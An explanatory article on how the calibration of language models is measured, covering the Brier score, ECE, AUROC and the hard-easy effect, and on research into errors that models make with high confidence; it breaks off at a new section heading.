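Models state many different confidence levels, so researchers usually divide the scale into ten equal bins. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 100%, which separates claims of certainty from near-certainty. Sánchez notes that a bin's accuracy should be compared with the average confidence of its answers, not with the bin's midpoint. In his test, all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers fell in the bin from 90% to 100%, and using the midpoint of 95% would have made a gap of 15.6 percentage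 points between confidence and accuracy look like 12.1.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the example's 100 answers is 18.025, so the score, which is the average per answer, is 0.18025.

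When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a confusing name, because a high value means bad calibration. It is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution measures discrimination: it is large when some groups are right much more often than others. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and it equals the score of someone who states that accuracy as the confidence for every answer. For the example:

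$$BS = 0.01525 - 0.0225 + 0.1875 = 0.18025$$

The model's confidence figures are therefore only slightly more useful than a confidence of 0.75 on every answer, which would score 0.1875. If the model kept the same groups but gave each a confidence equal to its accuracy (0.9, 0.6 and 0.6), the reliability term would be zero and the score would fall to 0.165. Rescaling confidence after training is meant to produce this kind of improvement.

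### Why a proper scoring rule rewards an honest report

A scoring rule is proper if a system gets the best score it can expect by reporting its actual credence. Suppose its credence in an answer is $q$ and it reports $p$. It expects to be right with probability $q$, so the Brier penalty it expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 0.95 raises the expected penalty to 0.1825, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.20.

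Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward overstated confidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, rather than the square of that distance. A system with a credence of 0.8 would then have an expected penalty of 0.32 if it reported 0.8, but only 0.20 if it reported 1. Whenever its credence was above a half, reporting 1 would give it the lowest expected penalty.

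Log loss is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, which is $-\ln p$ if the answer was right and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it was wrong. The example scores 0.545 on average, and a constant 0.75 would score 0.562. A wrong answer at 0.95 has a log loss of 3.0, one at 0.999 has 6.9, and one at exactly 1 has an infinite loss, whereas the Brier penalties for the same errors are 0.90, 0.998 and 1. Log loss is therefore better at exposing a few extreme errors, but a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite.

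ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score because it gives models an incentive to report honestly. But the prompt in their test asks for a probability without mentioning how they will score it, so the incentive could affect a model only if its training had used such a rule. Nor does a good score show that a system has credences at all. Properness concerns the score a system expects by its own credences. If a system has a credence of 0.95 in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, an honest report will score badly.

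When a system is scored on confidence in its own answers, it can get a perfect Brier score by always choosing a wrong option and stating a confidence of 0. The score should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

### Ranking without calibration

AUROC measures only discrimination. The example has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,044 pairs, and the two are tied in 537. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 1,312.5 / 1,875 = 0.70. Halving all the model's confidence figures would not change it.

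A model can be overconfident and still rank problems usefully by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50 per cent every time. It was often overconfident because it mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. It settled three of the eight conjectures that it rated in the eighties and only two of the 42 that it rated in the fifties. The ranking could therefore still help someone decide which conjectures to spend computing time on.

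In other cases, confidence does not even rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence had no relation to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a confidence figure mostly indicated which model had given it. If the more confident models are also the more accurate ones, pooling their answers will produce a respectable AUROC even though no model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

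### How much fifty answers can settle

In the example, the model made five errors at a confidence of 0.95, twice as many as expected. A calibrated system would do at least as badly fairly often:

$$P(\text{5 or more errors}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{50-k} \approx 0.10$$

So the 50 answers are weak evidence about whether the model's 95 per cent confidence is too high. For 45 right out of 50, the Wilson interval, a standard 95 per cent range for a proportion that works even in small samples, runs from 0.79 to 0.96, which includes 0.95. With 200 answers and the same error rate, the model would make 20 errors. A calibrated system with the same confidence would average ten, and its chance of making 20 or more would be well under 1 per cent.

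The evidence is stronger at 0.8, even though this group is smaller, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is four times as wide. A calibrated system would make 12 or more errors in 30 answers only about 1 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but Sánchez asked each question three times, and a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. His 123 answers per model therefore carry less information than answers to 123 different questions would.

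Chance also raises the ECE, because random deviations in a group's accuracy add to it whether they are upward or downward. A perfectly calibrated system with the example's confidence levels and group sizes would have an average ECE of about 0.05. An ECE of 0.105 on 100 answers is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, and a difference of 0.02 between two models on a small test may be due to chance.

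### How the measures mislead

The choice of bins can change the ECE a great deal. Suppose someone sorts the example's answers into only two bins, one for confidence of 0.9 or higher and one for everything below. The lower bin mixes the 30 overconfident answers with the 20 underconfident ones, so its average confidence is 0.68 and its accuracy is 0.60. The ECE drops from 0.105 to 0.065, even though the answers are the same, because part of the overconfidence at 0.8 cancels against the underconfidence at 0.5.

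Very narrow bins are no better, because a bin with one answer always has an accuracy of 0 or 1. If the confidence figures differed slightly and each answer had its own bin, the ECE would be about 0.30. Even a perfectly calibrated system with nearly the same figures would have an average ECE of 0.24.

Some researchers avoid bins by fitting a smooth curve. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people who judged whether blood cells were of an abnormal type, uses a curve with two parameters:

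$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ is the true frequency. Perfect calibration means $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, claims given a probability of 95 per cent are true 81 per cent of the time, and those given 5 per cent are true 19 per cent of the time. If $\alpha = 1$ but $\beta$ is not 0, the stated probabilities are too high or too low across the whole scale. Fitting the curve takes less data than binning, but it can miss a fault in one part of the scale if the true pattern has a different shape.

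A constant forecast has no discrimination but can still have a perfect ECE. The example's model would have had an ECE of exactly 0 if it had stated 0.75 for every answer, yet its varied forecast has the better Brier score, 0.18025 against 0.1875 for the constant one. In one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, models rated their confidence in answers supplied by the researchers, of which 52.1 per cent were right. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 53.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.02, but a model could get similar figures by answering "about 52 per cent" every time. Measuring how well o3 could tell the true answers from the false ones would require the AUROC or the resolution. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the same answers was 95.7 per cent, so it could not be relied on to catch the false ones.

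Averages can also hide overconfidence at high confidence levels. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.999 and ten are wrong. The ECE is 0.009, which is close to perfect, yet the system has made ten times as many errors as its confidence implies. Its Brier score is less than 1 per cent worse than if it had stated its actual accuracy of 0.99, while its log loss is 25 per cent worse. For anyone worried about confident errors, the useful figures are the number of answers above a stated confidence threshold and how many of them are wrong.

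### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues asked their eleven models, which date from 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence in each answer. Confidence averaged 88 per cent, while 79 per cent of the answers were right. The gap varied widely between tests. On reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 79 per cent and it was right 93 per cent of the time. On logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, its confidence averaged 86 per cent but it was right only 36 per cent of the time.

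Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. How hard a question is depends on the person or model answering it. The reasoning model o3 was underconfident on the same logic questions, getting 97 per cent right with a confidence of 82 per cent.

Tests on different subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model learns, for instance, that an American man has reached the age of 25. It guesses his age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess $g$, a margin $r$, a sex $s$ and an age already reached $a$, the correct confidence is

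$$P(g - r \le Y \le g + r \mid Y \ge a,\, s)$$

where $Y$ is the age at death. The researchers computed it from official US life tables by taking each age in the range, multiplying the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and adding up the results. Each answer thus has a known probability of being right, and no luck enters into the accuracy figure.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than the true probability did.

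The five models sold as reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The researchers also calculated how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty perfectly, and a slope near 1 means it hardly responds. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of 80 per cent.

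Some of the reasoning models may have been reciting the life tables. Using another model as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of this in about 71 per cent of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Recitation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 replies and still had a slope of 0.18. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers removed every suspicious reply.

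### Is the effect only regression to the mean?

Michael and colleagues regard regression to the mean as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a system is right on 50 per cent of hard questions and 100 per cent of easy ones, with an average of 75 per cent. If its confidence moves only half as far from 75 per cent as its accuracy does, it will state 62.5 per cent confidence on the hard questions and 87.5 per cent on the easy ones. It is then overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, without any general tendency to overrate itself. This explanation doesn't require a motive, such as a wish to feel competent, as some accounts of human overconfidence do.

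Sorting questions by how models performed can produce a similar pattern by itself. If researchers label questions as hard because models got them wrong, some will be in that group through bad luck, and the models' confidence will look too high on them. LifeEval avoids this because it bases difficulty on life tables, not on the models' performance. It therefore measures a real failure to adjust confidence to difficulty, even if noise causes that failure.

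Regression to the mean fits the reasoning models' results well. On LifeEval they showed a mild hard-easy effect but no overall overconfidence, as their confidence averaged 53.5 per cent and their accuracy 54.2 per cent. The chat models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence and 52.8 per cent accuracy. A noisy signal centred on the right value would not raise average confidence 14 points above accuracy, so the chat models must also have a general bias toward high figures.

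A model's average overconfidence on a test may depend heavily on how hard the test is. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions about many cultures in their own languages, found that most models were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when they stated more than 90 per cent confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34 points, for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, to 68 points, for Qwen3-Next. The same models could appear far better calibrated on easier questions.

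### ConfidenceBench and a human volunteer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 newer models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions required imagining physical scenes, such as what happens to a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were exact calculations, and a third group asked for particular words from famous books. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

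The table adds a column that the researchers did not report. It gives the Brier score that would result from stating one's overall accuracy as the confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
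| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, which lowers the score whatever confidence it states. Claude's confidence figures helped more, bringing its score 0.079 below the constant forecast's, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The volunteer's figures gave the largest improvement in the table, 0.103. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave no improvement, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55 per cent confidence every time.

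Which model is best calibrated depends on the measure. GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The volunteer has the lowest ECE, though one person's 200 answers are weak evidence about people in general.

More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but the score was slightly worse at the high setting, at 0.121. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25 per cent confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct far more often than that. The volunteer got 28 per cent right. Perhaps some of the questions were easier to guess than their author intended.

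### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. When it first appeared, the models tested were right less than 10 per cent of the time and had RMS calibration errors above 80 points. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 and o4-mini had much lower errors than their predecessors. By that August, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right 25.3 per cent of the time, with an error of 50. The top entry on the latest version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, is right 54.8 per cent of the time, with an error of 39.

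A model's calibration error can fall as its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence does not change. If it states 94 per cent confidence in every answer, the error is 84 points at an accuracy of 10 per cent and 39 points at an accuracy of 54.8 per cent. The top entry's figures are consistent with a model that states the same confidence for every answer.

The second entry must have become less confident. Its accuracy is 46.5 per cent and its RMS error is only 20 points. Average overconfidence can't exceed the RMS error, so its average confidence is at most about 67 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy on the same questions, 46.4 per cent, but its RMS error is 51 points. Question difficulty therefore can't explain the 31-point difference.

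The organisers built the exam to be hard for language models, which inflates the models' measured overconfidence. They accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, so the original collection left out hard-looking questions that those models could answer. Mistakes in the answer key inflate measured overconfidence further, because a confident right answer then counts as a confident error. The organisers have removed mistakes reported by the public and now maintain a regularly corrected version.

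Newer models are more accurate still. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80 per cent right on a refined set of 1,000 questions. But neither accuracy nor an RMS error averaged over the whole exam measures how often a model is wrong when it states a confidence of 95 per cent or more.

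## Finding the errors a model is sure of

Calibration is measured over whole sets of answers, so finding confident errors requires checking answers one at a time. Researchers confirm that an answer is wrong, test whether the model can answer the same question correctly in other circumstances, set a threshold for certainty, and vary the wording to see whether the error recurs. Simhi and colleagues did this with several open models in two 2025 studies, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK*.

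The table applies their percentages for one small model, Mistral-7B, to 10,000 questions of the kind people type into Google. The counts are approximate because the percentages come from slightly different sets of prompts.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Asked | 10,000 |
| Answered correctly in all six attempts | 3,110 |
| Answered wrongly after a change of prompt | 285 |
| Answered wrongly with high certainty | 113 |
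| Answered wrongly with high certainty again, under another prompt | 65 |

### Confirming that the answer is wrong

*HACK* counts an answer as an error if it doesn't exactly match the answer key. The researchers read 40 of these errors and found one that was essentially correct, so the true share of correct answers among the errors could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per cent. The share is higher among confident errors, because models tend to be surer of right answers. For example, if 1,000 apparent errors include 25 right answers, and all 25 are among the 200 confident errors, then one in eight of the "confident errors" is correct.

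*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used stricter rules, which excluded an apparent error if, for example, it contained a synonym of the right answer or differed from it by only a letter or two. The rules removed between 10 and 45 per cent of the apparent errors, but not "species richness". An answer key can also be too narrow. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, one model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. This is wrong because she is the author, but the key listed only the American publisher, Scholastic, so "Bloomsbury", the British publisher, would not have matched either.

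The correct answer to some questions is disputed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example from a test of social bias. A straight man and a gay man go into a clothing store. The straight man spends a long time trying things on while the gay man stands and watches. Asked who was uninterested in fashion, a model chose "Not enough information" in all five samples, but the answer key lists the gay man. The gay man's watching is weak evidence that he is uninterested in fashion, so the model's answer is at least defensible, though its consistency doesn't show whether the answer is right.

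When almost every model fails the same question, the answer key is also worth checking. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam, and accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0.3 to 98.7 per cent. The lowest-scoring problems may simply be hard, but a mistake in the key would also produce scores that low.

### Testing whether the model knows the answer

Simhi and colleagues gave each model six attempts at every question, each time after three solved examples. In one attempt the model always picked the most likely next token, and in the other five it sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the models got about 66 per cent of the questions right every time and about 30 per cent wrong every time. On Natural Questions, the set of Google searches, the shares were about 31 and 62 per cent. The researchers discarded the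 questions with mixed results, which made up less than 6 per cent of either set.

Six right answers are good evidence that a model knows a fact, but not proof. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly would get all five samples right about a third of the time. But there can't be many such questions, or more of them would have a mix of right and wrong answers. Six wrong answers are weaker evidence of ignorance, because other research has found that a model can contain a fact and still answer wrongly every time.

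Adjusting the models' internal activity corrected more errors where the model had passed the knowledge test, but about four-fifths of those errors remained. This result supports the division as a whole but can't show what a model knew in a particular case.

Combining knowledge with certainty gives four kinds of error, which *HACK* names as follows:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
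| Model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The name "uninformed guess" is misleading, because the category also includes falsehoods the model memorised in training. Both studies focus on certainty misalignment, where ignorance can't explain the error.

### Prompts that lead a model astray

The researchers put different text before each question to bring out errors on questions the model could answer. One prompt was the child's request for help with a school project. Another, full of typos, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. Alice is smarter, and the model has to answer as Bob. *HACK* added prompts written in various personas, prompts that demanded accuracy, and 56 "realistic" prompts modelled on ordinary requests, which human raters judged neutral.

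Every kind of prompt produced errors. The models answered incorrectly between 3.7 and 6.4 per cent of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they had known, and between 7.1 and 13.9 per cent of those from Natural Questions. Prompts that demanded accuracy were little or no better than the others. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. After a similar instruction, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

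Some of these errors may have occurred because the model had fewer examples to follow, not because of the wording, since the new prompts contained one solved example and the knowledge test had used three. But wording clearly affects which questions the model gets wrong. For any two kinds of prompt, only 29 to 47 per cent of the questions it got wrong under at least one were wrong under both.

### Where to set the threshold

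The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big(\text{wrong answers above } t \;+\; \text{right answers below } t\Big)$$

The result depends heavily on how many answers of each sort go into the calculation. Take two possible thresholds for an imaginary model:

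| Threshold | Right answers below it | Wrong answers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 15% |

If a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a threshold of 0.5 misplaces 85 answers (45 right and 40 wrong) and a threshold of 0.8 misplaces 195 (180 right and 15 wrong). The formula therefore gives 0.5, and 40 per cent of the errors count as certain. With 100 answers of each sort, the totals are 45 and 35, so the formula gives 0.8 and only 15 per cent of the errors count as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers in both studies because this makes it harder for an error to count as certain.

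Models were highly certain of between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors that *HACK* found on questions whose answers they knew. The figures for Mistral-7B and its "Instruct" version, which was further trained to follow instructions, show how much this share depends on the measure of certainty.

| | First-token probability | Gap to runner-up | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
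| Mistral, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | 22.4% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct, Natural Questions | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

These are percentages of the errors made despite knowledge, which are a small part of all the answers. In the example of 10,000 questions, the 113 highly certain errors are about 1 per cent of the answers.

One objection is that the number of certain errors depends on the threshold researchers choose. Unless a measure separates right from wrong answers perfectly, some errors will score above any reasonable threshold. The thresholds were also sometimes low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a threshold of 0.5 for Mistral's first-token probability, which is far below near-certainty. About 20 per cent of Mistral's errors met that threshold. About 20 per cent of Mistral-Instruct's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, which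 is much more worrying.

The researchers tried other thresholds and reworded the child's request. They also lowered the sampling temperature for semantic entropy, which produced even more certain errors. A version of Google's Gemma three times the size made errors that were as certain as the smaller version's or slightly more so. These checks are good evidence that models make confident errors on questions they can answer, but they don't justify any single percentage, since switching measures can double it.

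### Counting the errors that persist

If high-certainty errors were noise, different prompts would produce them on different questions. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the lists of high-certainty errors from pairs of prompts. They divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Two lists of 100 with 40 questions in common have a similarity of 40/160, or 25 per cent.

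For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the lists of errors the model was certain of under two prompts had a similarity of 40.6 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for random selections of the same number of errors. If the two lists are equally long, about 58 in every 100 of these errors came back under the second prompt. The number was lower for other models and for semantic entropy, down to about 23 in 100. The errors thus persisted much more than chance would explain, but in most of these comparisons more than half of them disappeared when the prompt changed.

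*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also makes a stricter comparison, with the errors the models were least certain of. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the similarity was 21.2 per cent for the most certain errors and 17.7 per cent for the least certain. Much of the persistence in that model therefore seems to come from the questions themselves, which the model answers with about the same certainty under either prompt. For Mistral-Instruct on TriviaQA, the figures were 36.5 and 14.4 per cent, so its most certain errors did persist more than its least certain ones.

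Two prompts are enough to compare thousands of questions, but to judge a single suspicious answer, it makes more sense to try ten or twenty wordings and count how often the same false proposition comes back. Jaccard similarity doesn't measure that repetition, because a question stays on both lists even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

### Xu and colleagues on "delusions"

The knowledge test leaves out every question a model always gets wrong, which for Mistral was 64 per cent of Natural Questions. This can exclude confident errors, because a model can be very sure of a falsehood it has learned. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted confident errors whether or not the model could have answered correctly. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its right answers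 to the same set of questions. In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief held with extraordinary conviction. Using the term for a model implies that the model believes its wrong answer, but the researchers measured only confidence, as a stand-in for belief.

The table shows the share of each model's errors on TriviaQA that met this definition. The "True" column uses the probability the model assigned to the word "True" when it evaluated its own answer.

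| | Accuracy | Token probability | Sampling agreement | "True" | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.6% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.2% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.3% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |

Mistral's 91.8 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because it mainly reflects how little information the model's stated confidence contains. If a model states 100 per cent confidence for most of its answers, right or wrong, and a lower figure for a few, its average for right answers will be just under 100. Every error at 100 per cent is then above that average and counts as a delusion.

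The largest models made fewer errors, but their samples were more likely to agree on the errors that remained. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, delusions by this measure fell from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent of all answers but rose from 32.1 to 41.9 per cent of errors. When confidence was measured by token probability instead, delusions made up about the same share of errors in both versions.

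Xu and colleagues also tested how persistent these answers were. They prompted the models to refuse questions they couldn't answer, fine-tuned them to say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers, and asked them to reconsider their answers. Each time, delusions persisted more than other errors. This is partly expected, because a very probable answer leaves little probability for "I don't know" or a different answer. The experiments do show that asking "are you sure?" is least effective on delusions, the errors for which users most need it.

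Both teams used models from 2024 or earlier. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still give confident wrong answers "at significant rates", according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### Why looking for doubt doesn't find them

When a model is sure of an error, it doesn't show signs of doubt such as low token probabilities or disagreement between samples. Simhi and colleagues tested three filters that rely on such signs, and each missed a substantial share of the errors on questions the model knew the answer to. The filter that counted different answers among the samples performed worst.

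This failure follows partly from the definition, since an error counts as certain only if it scores high on a measure much like the one the filter uses. Combining several measures is of limited help. When Xu and colleagues combined token probability, sampling agreement and the "True" test for Llama-3.3-70B, 44.4 per cent of its TriviaQA errors still counted as delusions, compared with 32.2 per cent for token probability alone.

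A method that catches errors well on average can still do poorly on the ones a model is sure of. *HACK* compared how well several methods caught errors in general with how well they caught highly certain ones. Methods based on certainty did well overall but much worse on errors the model was sure of, and prompts that asked the model to reflect did worst. Probes, which don't rely on signs of doubt, did only slightly worse on these errors than overall. A probe trained with extra examples of highly certain errors did best, but it beat existing methods by only 1 to 5 per cent.

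These probes were trained on random halves of the question sets used to test them, so their success doesn't show whether a model can recognise its confident errors on unfamiliar subjects.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered general science and other academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Some came in both four-option and ten-option versions, making five question sets. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model might train on other medical specialties and be tested on ophthalmology.

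For each question, they read off the probabilities the model gave to the options. They defined its accuracy as the probability of the right option, and its consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

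The researchers added a probe to each model and trained the two together, with accuracy as the target. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of this gain may come from replacing a stated number with a probe.

The predictions failed on errors that the model made consistently. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy where its accuracy was near 1, but also on many questions where its accuracy was near 0 because it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. Its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model had learned to predict how consistent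 its answer was, although training had rewarded it only for predicting whether the answer was right.

On arithmetic, however, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attributed this to the test topics, which were much closer to the training topics in arithmetic than in medicine or science. To test this explanation, they tried every trained model on all five sets. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on everything else. Predictions from models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions do not in themselves make a model's accuracy easy to predict.

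The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance therefore matters a good deal but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to looking inward, which works on any subject, and tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from a record of the model's results, which helps only on subjects the record covers.

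A model that learned a falsehood from its training text may hold it the same way it holds a truth, so both may produce the same internal signal. The researchers therefore suggest that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from the model's internal signals. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because it covered only small models answering without written reasoning, and a signal that one training method failed to find could still exist.

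There is also other evidence that learned confidence depends at least partly on familiar questions. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a weaker model to predict a stronger model's accuracy and found that they carried over poorly to new question sets. But *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination in subjects the models had not trained on, including medicine and law. These findings are compatible because consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, so a model that only tracks consistency will look better on average in a new subject and still miss its confident errors.

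### Answers that change from day to day

Errors that come and go are easier to find, because repeating the question can reveal them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Fact checkers graded the answers by hand on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.

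Many of the answers were accurate, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Users would find it harder to notice that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or that several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. When a chatbot makes the same mistake every day, asking again makes it look more reliable because the answer doesn't change.

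Consistency and accuracy need separate scores. *Wrong and More Confident* gave the models its economics problems in five rounds and scored consistency by starting at 1 and subtracting 0.2 each time the final answer changed. A model that gave the same wrong answer in all five rounds would get the maximum score of 1.

Repeating a question daily also tests something different from taking ten samples in a minute. Companies update their chatbots, and search results change, so a new answer on Monday doesn't prove that the model was unsure on Sunday. The facts can also change. If a benefit rate goes up on Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's correct answer will be wrong, even though its answers are consistent.

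## Why learned systems make confident errors, and what reduces them

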